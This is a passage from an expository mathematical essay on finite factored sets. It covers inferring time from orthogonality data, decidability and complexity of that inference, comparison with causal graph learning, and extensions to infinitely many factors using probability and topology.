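The maps account for almost all of the growth, so the number of factorisations hardly matters here. With eight outcomes, each extra element multiplies the number of maps by eight.

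Simple reasoning about the database can remove many candidates. In the three-bit example, every model that fits has at least three factors, so a twelve-element model must have type 2 × 2 × 3. There are 48 ways to relabel its elements without changing the factorisation. Maps that differ only by such a relabelling are equivalent, which leaves about 1.4 billion different candidates. A computer could check these one by one, and they include Garrabrant's model.

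Garrabrant also proposes a version of the problem in which the map may be undefined on some elements. This would suit filtered data, where the observer never sees some of what happens. Each element then has one extra possibility, so with twelve elements and eight outcomes the number of maps rises from 8¹² to 9¹², about four times as many. Garrabrant describes the resulting inference as weaker.

### Refuting a claim and confirming it

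A single model can refute a claim about order. For example, if the two-bit database contained only the entry "X is orthogonal to V", X would not have to be strictly before Y. A counterexample is a model with two elements and one factor, in which one element maps to 00 and the other to 11. The bits are always equal, so V is constant and orthogonal to everything, including X. X and Y have the same history, so neither is strictly before the other.

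Confirming a claim by the same method is much harder. If a search of every model with up to a hundred elements finds no exception, infinitely many larger models remain to be checked. The search can confirm the claim only if there is a known size limit below which every false claim has an exception. Each larger model would then have the same order among the observable variables as some model below the limit.

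Garrabrant had no such limit in 2021, and he left open whether the problem is decidable, that is, whether some procedure can take any orthogonality database and any claim about order and determine in finite time whether the claim follows. He described two simple searches. One goes through the models and can only show that a claim does not follow. The other looks for a formal proof that the claim follows, using the same kind of reasoning as his two examples. Running both side by side would decide every case if every claim that follows had a proof of this kind, but nobody had shown that.

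For a fixed number of outcomes, there must be a limit on the size of the models that need to be searched, because there are only finitely many databases and claims about order. Each claim that has an exception has a smallest model that refutes it, and the largest of these models gives the limit. This doesn't settle decidability, because the argument gives no way to calculate the limit. Some well-defined sequences of numbers grow faster than any sequence a program can compute, such as the longest time that a halting program of a given length can run.

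### Decidability and a limit on model size

According to *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*, Mayer's thesis proves that inferring time from data is decidable and so solves the problem that Garrabrant left open.

A direct argument leads to the same conclusion and gives a limit that a program can calculate. The argument starts from any model, however large, and shrinks it without changing the histories that matter. A smaller model with the same histories has the same orthogonalities and order, so it fits the same databases and refutes the same claims.

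The first step is to reduce the number of factors by merging any that belong to exactly the same histories into one factor that records all their values. If the histories are drawn as overlapping circles in a Venn diagram, each region then contains at most one factor, so the search only has to consider which regions are occupied. In the two-bit example, the three histories form seven regions, which can be empty or occupied in 2⁷ = 128 ways. Because any two of X, Y and V determine the third, no factor can be in just one history. Because X and V are orthogonal, no factor can be in both of their histories. Factors can therefore be only in the region shared by just X and Y or the region shared by just V and Y. The second region must be occupied because V is not constant. Only two of the 128 patterns remain, and X is strictly before Y in both.

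With conditional orthogonality, the diagram needs more circles. A conditional history depends only on how a variable divides the conditioning event, so there is one history for each way of dividing some subset of the outcomes into two or more parts. For four outcomes, there are 6 ways to divide a pair, 16 to divide a triple and 14 to divide the whole set, 36 in all. For eight outcomes, there are 20,891. After merging factors and dropping those that belong to none of these histories, a model for four outcomes has fewer than 2³⁶ factors, and a model for eight has fewer than 2²⁰⁸⁹¹.

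The second step reduces the number of values that each factor takes. A set of factors fails the definition of a conditional history only if two elements agree on those factors but give the variable different values, or if the splice of two elements falls outside the event. Either way, one pair of elements is enough to show the failure. The step keeps one such pair for every history and every set of factors that fails, discards every factor value that appears in none of the pairs, and keeps all combinations of the remaining values.

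The histories are unchanged, because every set of factors that failed before still has the pair that made it fail, and every set that succeeded still succeeds, since splicing elements with the remaining values never brings back a discarded value. With k factors there are at most 2ᵏ sets, so for four outcomes each factor keeps at most 2 × 36 × 2ᵏ values. The number of factors and the number of values now both have limits that depend only on the number of outcomes. A program can compute these limits, check every model within them, and stop.

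The limits are far too large to use. For four outcomes, the number of elements in the largest model to be checked has about 1.4 × 10²¹ digits. For eight outcomes, the number of digits itself has more than 12,000 digits. A more careful argument could probably lower these limits a great deal, because the shrinking steps allow for the worst case, in which every region of the diagram is occupied and every failing set of factors needs its own pair. By comparison, the models in Garrabrant's examples have four and twelve elements.

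Decidability therefore guarantees an answer, but checking models is still not a practical way to get it. Garrabrant had listed efficient inference as a separate problem and was unsure whether the search over proofs could be made fast enough. While preparing the decidability result for publication, Mayer wrote in a comment that efficient inference would probably be the next project.

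## Is the inference provably hard, or is the space merely large?

There appears to be no published proof that inferring time with factored sets is hard. The enormous numbers so far count candidates, and a fast method might skip almost all of them. Much of the difficulty depends on how the analyst describes the outcomes. When a table lists every outcome, checking a model and one useful part of the inference are both quick. When formulas over many bits describe the variables instead, both tasks become as hard as well-known problems with no known fast method. The complexity arguments below are derived from the definitions and are not published results.

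### What a hardness claim needs

The literature on factored sets supports the claims that the space is huge and that the known methods are slow, but not the claim that no fast method can exist.

In an interview with Filan (2021), *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant illustrated the size of the space with a causal graph of ten two-valued nodes. The nodes have 1,024 joint outcomes, and the number of variables definable on them is a Bell number with nearly 2,000 digits. The known general methods go through models or proofs one at a time. Garrabrant said that a computer should be able to search over proofs of one particular form, but that this might produce only some good examples and not practical inference.

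The third claim needs its own proof. Computer scientists usually call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has one. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and the hardest in coNP are called coNP-complete. A fast method for any of these problems would give a fast method for all the others. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

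A large count is weak evidence of hardness because many of the things counted may be redundant, as they are in the orthogonality database. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the history of a variable is the union of the histories of its individual values. Two variables are therefore orthogonal given an event exactly when every value of one is orthogonal to every value of the other. So the whole database follows from facts about which two-way divisions of each event are orthogonal to each other. An event with m outcomes has 2ᵐ⁻¹ − 1 such divisions, and each pair of them gives one fact, counting a division paired with itself. Summed over all events, that makes 58 facts instead of 3,375 triples for a space of four outcomes, and 47,188 facts instead of about 7 × 10¹⁰ triples for a space of eight.

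Hardness also makes sense only as the number of outcomes grows. For any fixed number of outcomes, there are finitely many databases, so some program could store all the answers.

### Outcomes listed in a table

Suppose a table lists every element of a factored set S, with its part in each factor and its value for each variable. Every factor has at least two parts, so a set with k factors has at least 2ᵏ elements. The factors have 2ᵏ subsets, so finding a history requires testing at most |S| subsets. Each test goes through the pairs of elements in the conditioning event and checks that their splice stays in the event and keeps the variable's value. There are at most |S|² pairs, so the whole search takes at most |S|³ splices. Garrabrant's twelve-element model has three factors, so the limit is 8 × 144 = 1,152 splices.

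Garrabrant described to Filan another way to handle conditional orthogonality. It merges factors no more than necessary to make the conditioning event a rectangle with respect to each merged factor. A program can then test each merged factor separately by checking whether changing that factor alone can change the variable. Without the merging, a set of factors that meets the requirements for a history can fail them when another factor is added. For example, if two coins are known to match and a third is separate, the third coin alone meets both requirements for its own history, but adding the first coin to the set violates the rectangle condition.

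It is easy to check whether a proposed model with at most m elements fits a given database, so deciding whether such a model exists is in NP, with the model's table as the certificate. This assumes that the input is at least m symbols long. If m were written in ordinary digits, a seven-digit limit could require a table with millions of rows. Being in NP doesn't make the problem hard, and whether it is NP-complete seems to be open. Without the size limit m, this argument for membership in NP fails, because the bound that makes the problem decidable allows models far too large to write out.

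One part of the inference needs no search through models. If two elements of a model differ in only one factor, any variable that differs between them has that factor in its history. Orthogonal variables have no factors in common in their histories, so at most one of them can differ. Each orthogonality in the database therefore rules out some pairs of outcomes, because changing a single factor can't lead from one to the other. If every remaining pair that differs in X also differs in Y, then X is before Y in every model that fits. If X were not before Y in one of these models, some factor would be in h(X) but not in h(Y), and changing that factor could change X without changing Y.

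In the two-bit example, X ⊥ V rules out the pairs 00–10 and 01–11, because X and V both differ within each pair. The other four pairs all differ in Y, so X and V are both before Y.

With n outcomes there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so this test runs in polynomial time. When the database contains only unconditional orthogonalities, the test also finds every claim of the form "X is before Y" that follows from them. If a remaining pair differs in X but not in Y, those two outcomes form a model with two elements and one factor, which is a counterexample to the claim. Any variable that has the same value for both outcomes is constant in that model, and so orthogonal to everything.

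A conditional orthogonality also rules out pairs, provided the two outcomes agree on the variable being conditioned on. Entries where two variables are *not* orthogonal are harder to use. In the three-bit example, the test shows that X is before Y. It does not show that Y is before Z, because that proof relies on X and Z not being orthogonal.

### Variables given as formulas

Tables soon become too long to write. The forum thread *using finite factored sets for causal representation* asks whether an algorithm based on factored sets could learn objects from a video. Even a ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white frame has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. A practical description would have to give each variable as a formula or circuit that computes its value from the bits.

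A single orthogonality can then be hard to check. Let the factors be a collection of bits, and let φ be a logical formula over all of them except bit 1. Consider two variables:

- Y is bit 1.
- X is whether bit 1 is on and φ holds.

If some setting of the other bits makes φ true, then switching bit 1 under that setting changes X. Bit 1 is therefore in h(X), so X and Y are not orthogonal. If no setting makes φ true, then X is always false, so its history is empty and it is orthogonal to Y. So X and Y are orthogonal exactly when φ is unsatisfiable, and deciding whether φ is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete.

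Checking orthogonality is therefore at least that hard. It is also no harder, because a failure of orthogonality has a short certificate. The certificate consists of a shared factor and two pairs of elements. The elements of each pair differ only in that factor, and X changes value within one pair while Y changes value within the other. Deciding whether two variables are orthogonal is thus coNP-complete when they are given as formulas or circuits. Conditional orthogonality is at least as hard, since it includes the unconditional case.

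This is consistent with the result for tables. If φ has 30 bits, it may fit on one line, but the table has 2³¹ (about two billion) rows. A method that is fast relative to the length of the table can therefore still be impractically slow relative to the length of the formula.

The result concerns exact answers in the worst case. Many practical problems are easier, and satisfiability solvers handle many large formulas. The exact answer can also be irrelevant in practice because a dependence can be too weak to detect. Suppose the bits are fair and only one of the 2⁵⁰ settings of the other bits satisfies φ. Then X is true only once in 2⁵¹ trials on average, and no realistic sample would reveal that X and Y are dependent. An analyst who needs only dependences above some minimum strength can look for them by sampling. Garrabrant told Filan that temporal inference makes most sense for a trial that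 one can repeat "an obnoxious number of times".

Inferring order is also hard with short descriptions, even if every variable depends on at most four bits. The proof uses a standard NP-complete problem. Given some points, with lines joining certain pairs of them, can we colour each point red, green or blue so that joined points always have different colours? We can turn any such drawing into a database. Let the outcomes be all possible strings of bits, with three bits for each point (one per colour) and two extra bits, P and Q. The database has these entries:

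- For each point, any two of its colour bits are orthogonal.
- For each line, the red bits of its two ends are orthogonal, as are the green bits and the blue bits.
- For each point, P is orthogonal to the parity of P and the point's three colour bits, that is, to whether an odd number of those four bits are 1.

All these entries are unconditional, so the pair test gives the exact answer. "P is before Q" does not follow from the database if and only if some pair of outcomes differs in P but not in Q and no entry rules it out. In such a pair, P differs, so the parity for each point cannot. An even number of the four bits must then differ, so one or three of the point's colour bits do. The colour bits are orthogonal to one another, so at most one can differ. The one that differs gives the point its colour, and the entries for the lines ensure that joined points get different colours. Conversely,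 any valid colouring gives such a pair. "P is before Q" therefore follows from the database exactly when no valid colouring exists, so deciding whether it follows is coNP-complete.

Four points all joined to one another need four colours. The database for this example has 34 entries about 14 bits. P has to be constant, so it is before Q in every model that fits. If a table listed all 16,384 outcomes, the pair test could confirm this by checking about 134 million pairs. With a hundred points, the table would have to list 2³⁰² outcomes.

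### The size of a translated causal graph

The translation of causal graphs into factored spaces by Garrabrant and colleagues seems to add another difficulty, because it gives each node one factor for every joint setting of its parents. In a chain A → B → C of two-valued nodes, A has one factor, and B and C have two each. These five factors make 32 elements for only 8 outcomes. If a two-valued node has ten two-valued parents, which have no parents themselves, it needs 1,024 factors and the parents need one each. These 1,034 factors make 2¹⁰³⁴ elements for 2,048 outcomes.

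The list of factors is not excessive, though. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the distributions that fit the graph correspond one to one with those that make the factors independent. Each factor's distribution gives a node's probabilities under one setting of its parents. Using the causal graph requires a table of these probabilities anyway, and the table for a node with ten binary parents has 1,024 rows, one for each factor.

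The number of elements is large because of this particular construction. A single factor can replace all the factors of a two-valued node if we know how its conditional probabilities are ordered. We can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and set the node to 1 if the number is below the probability that the node is 1 given its parents' setting. If the parents have m possible settings, the m probabilities divide the range into at most m + 1 intervals. The number affects the node only through the interval it falls in, so one factor with m + 1 values is enough. The factor with values "0", "1" and "copy" in the three-bit example is the case m = 2.

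| Causal graph, two-valued nodes | Outcomes | Factors in the 2024 construction | Elements in the 2024 construction | Elements with one factor per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| A → B → C | 8 | 5 | 32 | 18 |
| Ten parents, one child | 2,048 | 1,034 | about 1.8 × 10³¹¹ | 1,049,600 |

The published construction covers every ordering of the conditional probabilities. The smaller space covers only one, which is enough to fit a model to a particular distribution.

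### How causal graph learning copes

Learning causal graphs also involves a huge space. There are 543 causal graphs on four labelled variables and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ on ten. (The 1,024 joint outcomes of ten two-valued variables have about 10²⁶³⁰ factorisations into ten two-part factors.)

For causal graphs there is also a hardness proof. Methods for finding these graphs often score each one on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. David Chickering proved in 1996 that finding the graph with the best score is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even if each node may have at most two parents. In 2004, Chickering, David Heckerman and Christopher Meek showed that the problem remains hard with unlimited data, even for an analyst who can look up the answer to any question about independence. An orthogonality database supplies similar answers, but their proof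 is about graphs and does not automatically apply to factored sets.

Exact methods can still learn small causal graphs. They usually score a graph by adding up local scores, each of which depends only on one node and its parents. Every causal graph has a node with no outgoing arrows, so a program can find the best graph for a set of variables by trying each variable as that last node and reusing the best graph for the others. With ten variables, it stores one result for each of 1,024 subsets instead of examining all 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs. Forty variables have about a trillion subsets, which limits this approach to a few dozen variables.

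Greedy methods can handle more variables because they change one arrow at a time and recalculate only the local scores that the change affects. Chickering showed that greedy equivalence search, one such method, finds the right class of graphs given unlimited data and faithfulness. Continuous methods replace the arrows with numerical weights and add a smooth penalty that is zero only when the weights contain no cycle. A program can then adjust all the weights together by following the slope of the score, though it may stop at a graph that is not the best.

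### Which shortcuts carry over

All these methods start from a fixed list of variables, which factored sets were meant to do without. Local scores still work if the elements of the factored set are the observed outcomes themselves. The best fit for a given factorisation treats its factors as independent, each with its observed frequencies. The lower the sum of the factors' entropies (their uncertainties in bits), the better the fit. In the earlier example with probabilities 0.54, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.36, the sums are 1.440 for {X, V}, 1.450 for {Y, V} and 1.952 for {X, Y}, so {X, V} fits best.

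Greedy search is also possible here, but changing a single factor usually destroys the factorisation. Swapping two outcomes in the grid is safer. If the rows give the first bit and the columns give the second, swapping 10 and 11 turns {X, Y} into {X, V}. Chickering's guarantee seems to have no counterpart here, so a search by swaps could get stuck at a local optimum.

If several elements map to the same outcome, the probability of the outcome is a sum over those elements. The logarithm of that sum does not separate into one term per factor, so the score cannot be computed factor by factor. This shortcut therefore does not work for models with unobserved distinctions, including those with learned latent variables.

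Some rules for combining independences do carry over. Garrabrant and colleagues show that structural independence satisfies the composition axiom. If X is orthogonal to Y and to Z separately, it is orthogonal to the two together, so the analyst does not need to test the combination. Statistical independence can fail to satisfy this axiom, as it does for the uniform distribution on four outcomes.

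Sparsity carries over only in part. In a sparse causal graph, each node has few parents. The equivalent for factored sets is that each variable depends on few factors. If every formula uses at most three bits, an eight-row table describes each variable completely, and checking orthogonality is easy. But very few possible variables are this simple. Ten two-part factors give 2¹⁰²³ − 1 two-valued variables, and at most 15,240 of them depend on three factors or fewer. The colouring argument also shows that inferring order can remain hard even when each variable depends on only a few of the observed bits. Restricting the inference to a chosen list of simple variables would bring back the choice that Garrabrant set out to avoid.

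## What goes wrong when there are infinitely many factors?

All the results so far are about finite sets. A set of outcomes can be infinite because some factor has infinitely many values, or because there are infinitely many factors. Every variable still has a history as long as the number of factors is finite. With infinitely many factors, some variables have no history, and the fundamental theorem appears to fail.

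### Finitely many factors of any size

Garrabrant calls a factored set finite-dimensional if it has finitely many factors. The interview with Filan uses the example of the plane, which has two factors, the horizontal and vertical coordinates, each with infinitely many values. Whether a point is left of the vertical axis depends only on the horizontal coordinate, and whether it is above the horizontal axis depends only on the vertical one, so the two variables are orthogonal.

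An endless sequence of coin tosses is the opposite case, with infinitely many factors that each have two values. Any set with infinitely many factors is uncountable, because even two values per factor give as many combinations as there are infinite strings of bits. A countable set, such as the whole numbers, can therefore have only finitely many factors.

The proof that histories exist works unchanged for the plane. It takes the sets of factors that fix a variable and intersects them two at a time. This takes finitely many steps because k factors have only 2ᵏ subsets, however many values each factor has. The same proof works for conditional histories, so orthogonality and time are also well defined.

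The proof of the fundamental theorem does not carry over so easily. It uses one unknown for each part of each factor and writes the probability of an event as a sum with one term per element. If a factor has infinitely many parts, there are infinitely many unknowns, and the sums can have infinitely many terms. On a continuous set, every element may have probability zero, so adding up their probabilities does not give the probability of an event. Garrabrant nevertheless conjectured that the theorem holds for every finite-dimensional factored set.

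The forum post *Countably Factored Spaces* uses topology to allow infinitely many factors. It reports that Filan proved the theorem for countable sets, with essential help from the forum member TurnTrout. They replaced the polynomials with power series. *The fundamental theorem for measurable factor spaces* presents a measure-theoretic version of the theorem for any finite number of factors.

One version of the conjecture also follows from the finite theorem, using the shrinking step that limited model size. Suppose two variables are not orthogonal given some event. Because there are only finitely many factors, the step reduces the set to a finite factored set with the same two conditional histories, so the variables are still not orthogonal there. By the finite theorem, some distribution on this smaller set makes them dependent given the event. We can extend that distribution to the original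 set by giving every other element probability zero. So variables that are independent given the event in every distribution must be orthogonal given it. The converse is the easy direction, as before.

This argument relies on distributions concentrated on finitely many elements. A theorem about distributions with a density, such as the bell curve, needs measure theory.

### A variable with no history

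Suppose we toss infinitely many coins, with one factor for each coin, and ask whether there are finitely many heads. The first hundred coins can add at most a hundred heads, so the answer depends only on the coins after them. We can ignore any other finite set of coins for the same reason.

We can't ignore infinitely many coins, though. If all the coins we look at are tails, the ones we ignore might be all tails or all heads, and these two cases give different answers. A set of coins therefore fixes the answer exactly when it leaves out only finitely many coins.

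None of these sets is the smallest, because we can always leave out one more coin. Their intersection is empty, since each coin is missing from at least one of them. But the empty set fixes only constant variables, and this variable is not constant.

The finite proof fails with infinitely many factors because splicing handles one intersection at a time. For example, if infinitely many coins all start as tails and we turn them to heads one by one, there are finitely many heads after every step. The number of heads becomes infinite only in the limit, when every coin is heads, and we can't reach that limit in finitely many steps.

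Many variables still have a history. If a finite set of factors fixes a variable, we only have to intersect subsets of that set, and there are finitely many of those. In the Game of Life on an unbounded board, there are infinitely many starting cells, but a cell at step t depends on at most (2t + 1)² of them. The fundamental theorem still holds for variables like these, because any three of them together depend on only finitely many factors.

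### The zero–one law

We could define the history as the intersection of all the sufficient sets, even when that intersection is not sufficient. The history of "finitely many heads" would then be empty, and the variable would be orthogonal to itself. In a finite factored set, only constants are orthogonal to themselves.

Surprisingly, probability theory agrees with this result. Kolmogorov's zero–one law covers events that depend on infinitely many independent factors but would not be affected by changing any finite number of them. Every such event has probability 0 or 1. For "finitely many heads" the reasoning goes as follows:

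1. The answer depends only on the coins after the hundredth, so it is independent of the first hundred coins.
2. The same holds for any other number, so the answer is independent of every finite stretch of the sequence.
3. The probabilities of finite stretches determine the distribution of the whole sequence, so the answer is independent of the whole sequence.
4. The sequence determines the answer, so the answer is independent of itself. Its probability p must satisfy p = p², which leaves only 0 and 1.

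With fair coins, the probability of finitely many heads is 0. If the nth coin lands heads with probability 1/(n + 1)², the expected number of heads is about 0.64, and the probability of finitely many heads is 1. So the variable behaves like a constant under every distribution that makes the coins independent, and the biases determine which one.

For this reason, Garrabrant wrote that the self-orthogonality might be desirable rather than a flaw. In the interview with Filan, he first called the match with Kolmogorov's law a coincidence, then took that back. He still disliked the definition because many other properties of histories would no longer hold.

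### All heads and all tails

In Garrabrant's other example, which uses the same coins, X is whether every coin lands heads and Y is whether every coin lands tails. These variables do have histories. If a set leaves out even one coin, the coins in the set all land heads both in the all-heads sequence and in the sequence where only the omitted coin is tails. So only the full set of coins determines X, and the same goes for Y. The two histories are identical, and X and Y should not be orthogonal.

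Garrabrant told Filan that one has to name all the coins before looking at any of them, so it does not count that a person checking for all heads can stop at the first tail.

With finitely many coins, the connection would show up in the statistics. Ten fair coins land all heads with probability 1/1,024, and all tails with the same probability. If these two events were independent, they would happen together about once in a million trials, but they never can.

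With infinitely many coins, the connection disappears from the statistics. Let pₙ be the probability that the nth coin lands heads. Then pₙ(1 − pₙ) is at most 1/4. Multiplying over the first n coins shows that

P(all heads) · P(all tails) ≤ (1/4)ⁿ.

This is true for every n, so the product on the left is zero, and at least one of the two events has probability zero. The other can still be likely. If the nth coin lands tails with probability 1/(n + 1)², the probability of all heads is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which converges to 1/2, while the probability of all tails is zero. An event with probability zero is independent of every event, so X and Y are independent in every distribution that makes the coins independent, even though they share every factor.

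That contradicts the harder half of the fundamental theorem, in which independence in every distribution implies orthogonality. Filan asked whether it would help to allow only measurable variables, meaning those whose values have well-defined probabilities. Garrabrant replied that this would not be enough. Both events here are measurable, since each is a list of conditions on single coins.

### Three candidate definitions

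Garrabrant considered three ways to define orthogonality for infinitely many factors:

- **Disjoint sets.** X and Y are orthogonal if some set of factors fixes X and another set, with no factor in common, fixes Y. This needs no histories, since time can also be defined from orthogonality alone.
- **Intersection.** The history of a variable is the intersection of all the sets that fix it, and orthogonality and time keep their old definitions.
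- **Merging.** Group the factors into finitely many blocks and treat each block as one large factor. X and Y are orthogonal if they are orthogonal in at least one such grouping.

In the conditional versions, sets of factors must also meet the rectangle condition. The table applies the definitions to the coins.

| Variables | Disjoint sets | Intersection | Merging | Independent in every product distribution |
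|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Finitely many heads" and itself | Not orthogonal | Orthogonal | Not orthogonal | Yes |
| "All heads" and "all tails" | Not orthogonal | Not orthogonal | Not orthogonal | Yes |
| "Finitely many heads" and the first coin | Orthogonal | Orthogonal | Orthogonal | Yes |

Under the disjoint-sets definition, "finitely many heads" is not orthogonal to itself because two sets that each leave out only finitely many coins always overlap. Merging gives the same answer because if we divide infinitely many coins into finitely many blocks, at least one block is infinite, and the variable depends on every infinite block. None of the definitions makes "all heads" orthogonal to "all tails", so the fundamental theorem still fails for arbitrary variables under all of them.

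The intersection definition fits the zero–one law, but it discards information about time. For example, under the other two definitions, whether finitely many even-numbered coins land heads is strictly before whether finitely many of all the coins land heads. Under the intersection definition, both variables have empty histories, so neither is strictly before the other.

Garrabrant preferred merging because of the compositional semigraphoid axioms, which are rules for combining independences and include the composition axiom. He conjectured that merging can satisfy them all and that the other two definitions cannot. His paper gives no examples of those two definitions failing, but simple ones can be built from the coins.

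The intersection definition violates weak union, the axiom that if X is orthogonal to Y and W together, then X is orthogonal to Y given W. This can happen even when every variable has just two values. Let X and Y both be whether there are finitely many heads, and let W be whether all the coins match. X has an empty history, so it is orthogonal to everything, including Y and W together. Once we learn that all the coins match, only the all-heads and all-tails sequences are left, and no splice of the two is allowed. Only the full set of coins then meets the requirements for a history, so X is no longer orthogonal to itself, and therefore not to Y, which is the same variable.

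The disjoint-sets definition violates contraction, the rule that if X is orthogonal to Y, and to W given Y, then X is orthogonal to Y and W together. A counterexample adds one more factor to the coins, a wheel that stops on a positive whole number. X is whether finitely many coins land heads, Y is the number on the wheel, and W is the result of the coin with that number.

- X is orthogonal to Y, because X depends only on the coins and Y only on the wheel.
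- X is orthogonal to W given Y. If the wheel shows 7, coin 7 fixes W and the other coins fix X.
- X is not orthogonal to Y and W together, because fixing both requires the wheel and every coin.

The middle step holds under the disjoint-sets definition, which allows a different split of the coins for each number on the wheel. Merging requires one grouping that works for all the numbers. Every coin would have to be in a finite block, which is impossible with infinitely many coins and finitely many blocks. The middle step therefore fails under merging, and contraction holds. Garrabrant notes that this freedom to vary the split is the main difference between the two definitions, and that it matters only when the variable being conditioned on has infinitely many values.

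Garrabrant's conjecture about merging follows from the case of finitely many factors, where his proofs of the axioms still work. Suppose an axiom has two premises, and each holds in a different grouping of the factors into finitely many blocks. We can form a third grouping, in which two factors share a block exactly when they share one in both of the others. This grouping also has finitely many blocks. Dividing blocks can only remove factors from a history, so variables that were orthogonal remain orthogonal. Both premises therefore hold in the third grouping, and so does the conclusion.

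### Why continuous time needs infinitely many factors

Garrabrant wanted the extension mainly because it might describe continuous time. In Pearl's causal graphs, each variable depends on its parents, the variables with arrows pointing directly to it. Continuous time has no next moment, so it is hard to say what a variable's parents would be. Factored sets don't use parents. They use a "before" relation that works like ancestry, so if X is before Y and Y is before Z, then X is before Z. An analyst can also replace any variable with a finer one, or add another between two existing ones, without changing the factors.

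Garrabrant connects this with a 2012 observation by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that physics looks much like a continuous version of a causal diagram. Garrabrant hoped that factored sets with infinitely many factors would offer a new way of looking at physics. In the interview with Filan, he said there was "a non-trivial chance of some pretty good applications in physics". He listed the infinite case among the projects he expected to leave to others.

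Making the factors larger is not enough for this purpose. If X is strictly before Y, the history of Y contains every factor in the history of X and at least one more. With k factors, a chain of variables in which each is strictly before the next can therefore have at most k + 1 members, even if every factor has a continuum of values. In the plane, which has two factors, the longest such chain has three members: a constant, one coordinate, and the whole point.

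A comment on *Countably Factored Spaces* points out that countably many factors are enough to allow something like continuous time, with another moment between any two. For example, suppose there is one two-valued factor for every fraction between 0 and 1, and let X(t) be the values of all the factors up to time t. The history of X(t) is exactly that set of factors. There is a fraction between any two times, so the earlier X(t) is always strictly before the later one, with more variables in between.

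The same construction also contains variables with no history. One example is whether all the factors agree from some moment before t until t. The factors in any interval ending at t determine this, however short the interval. But no factor before t lies in all of these intervals, so their intersection is empty, as it was for "finitely many heads".

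## Can topology extend the theory to infinitely many factors?

Topology can restore histories for infinitely many factors if we exclude some variables. Garrabrant had suggested to Filan that restricting partitions to "a certain shape" might save the infinite case. *Countably Factored Spaces*, posted in 2021 by the forum member Diffractor, develops one such restriction. The variable "finitely many heads" caused trouble because its value stays the same however many coins we turn over one by one, and then changes in the limit. Diffractor allows only variables that cannot jump in this way. History, time and the rules for combining independences then work as they do for finite sets, but the fundamental theorem holds only in part.

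### Which variables and events the rule allows

Diffractor starts with a compact metrizable space S. "Metrizable" means that some distance between points describes which points are near each other. "Compact" means that every sequence of points has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. The interval [0, 1] is compact, but it stops being compact if its endpoints are removed, because the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on approaches 0, which is then missing. Every finite set is compact.

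Infinite sequences of coin tosses also form a compact metrizable space. We can define the distance between two sequences as 1/n, where coin n is the first on which they differ. A series of sequences converges when each coin eventually stops changing. If we start from all tails and turn the coins to heads one by one, the results converge to all heads.

Diffractor counts a partition of S as a variable only if its quotient is Hausdorff. The quotient is the space formed by shrinking each part of the partition to a single point. A collection of parts is open in the quotient when their union is open in S, meaning that the union contains every point close enough to any of its members. The quotient is Hausdorff if any two different points in it lie in open sets that do not overlap.

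This condition amounts to continuity. A Hausdorff quotient of a compact metrizable space is also compact and metrizable, so we can define distances between the values of an allowed variable, and nearby outcomes have nearby values. Conversely, any continuous function from S to a metric space gives an allowed variable.

The parts of an allowed variable are closed, meaning they contain the limit of every convergent sequence of their members. But closed parts alone do not make a variable allowed. Suppose the factors are a number in [0, 1] and a bit, and a variable's value is the number, together with the bit if the number is exactly 0. Each part has at most two elements and is closed. But as the number shrinks to 0, the values approach both "0 with bit 0" and "0 with bit 1", so those two values cannot be separated by disjoint open sets.

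Diffractor also conditions only on closed events. Learning the value of an allowed variable always gives a closed event, and an allowed variable stays allowed when restricted to a closed event. In a finite set, every subset is closed and every partition is allowed, so the finite theory is a special case.

### Why every allowed variable has a history

The two requirements for a conditional history combine into a single test. A set C of factors is sufficient for X given E if, for any s and t in E, the splice that copies s on C and t on the other factors is in E and has the same value of X as s. Diffractor proves that there is always a smallest sufficient set:

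1. If C and D are sufficient, so is their intersection, by the same splicing argument as for finite sets.
2. Now take an endless shrinking sequence of sufficient sets, C₁ ⊇ C₂ ⊇ C₃ and so on, and let rₙ be the splice that copies s on Cₙ and t elsewhere. A factor that belongs to all the sets always has its value from s. Any other factor drops out at some stage and never returns, so from then on it has its value from t. Every coordinate of rₙ therefore settles down, and rₙ converges to the splice for the intersection of all the sets. Each rₙ lies in E and in the same part of X as s. That portion of E is closed, so it contains the limit too, and the intersection is sufficient.
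3. Finally, take any collection of sufficient sets, and number the factors. For each factor that some set in the collection leaves out, choose one such set. The chosen sets have the same intersection as the whole collection. Intersect the first two, then the first three, and so on. Each result is sufficient by step 1, and step 2 covers their limit.

The last step needs at most countably many factors, and a compact metrizable space never has more. Around any point, each ball of radius 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on contains a region around the point that restricts only finitely many factors, so together these regions restrict only countably many. If there were another factor, changing it alone would move the point by a positive distance smaller than every one of these radii, which is impossible.

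By the same reasoning, any union of sufficient sets is sufficient, even with conditioning. The joint history of several variables, even infinitely many, is therefore the union of their histories.

### What happens to the coins

For "finitely many heads", let Cₙ be all the coins after the nth, let s be all tails and let t be all heads. The splice rₙ has n heads followed by tails forever, so it has finitely many heads. But the limit of the splices is all heads, so the part "finitely many heads" is not closed. The rule therefore excludes this variable, for which the proof would fail at exactly this step.

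The rule also excludes "all heads", although that event did have a history. Take the sequences whose only tail is at position 1, at position 2, at position 3 and so on. Each contains a tail, but they converge to all heads. The same reasoning excludes "all tails", which removes the pair that contradicted the fundamental theorem.

A finer variable remains, the position of the first tail. Its value is 1/n if the first tail is coin n, and 0 if there are no tails. It is continuous, and its history contains every coin. The position of the first head has the same history. With fair coins these two variables are dependent, because coin 1 is always either the first head or the first tail.

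The Game of Life on an unbounded board behaves similarly. Whether a given cell is ever alive is not an allowed variable. A glider, a small pattern that travels across the board, can reach the cell from any distance. In a sequence of starting boards, each with a single glider heading for the cell from further away, the cell comes alive every time. But the sequence converges to the empty board, where the cell stays dead. The step at which the cell first comes alive is an allowed variable, if "never" counts as the limit of later and later steps.

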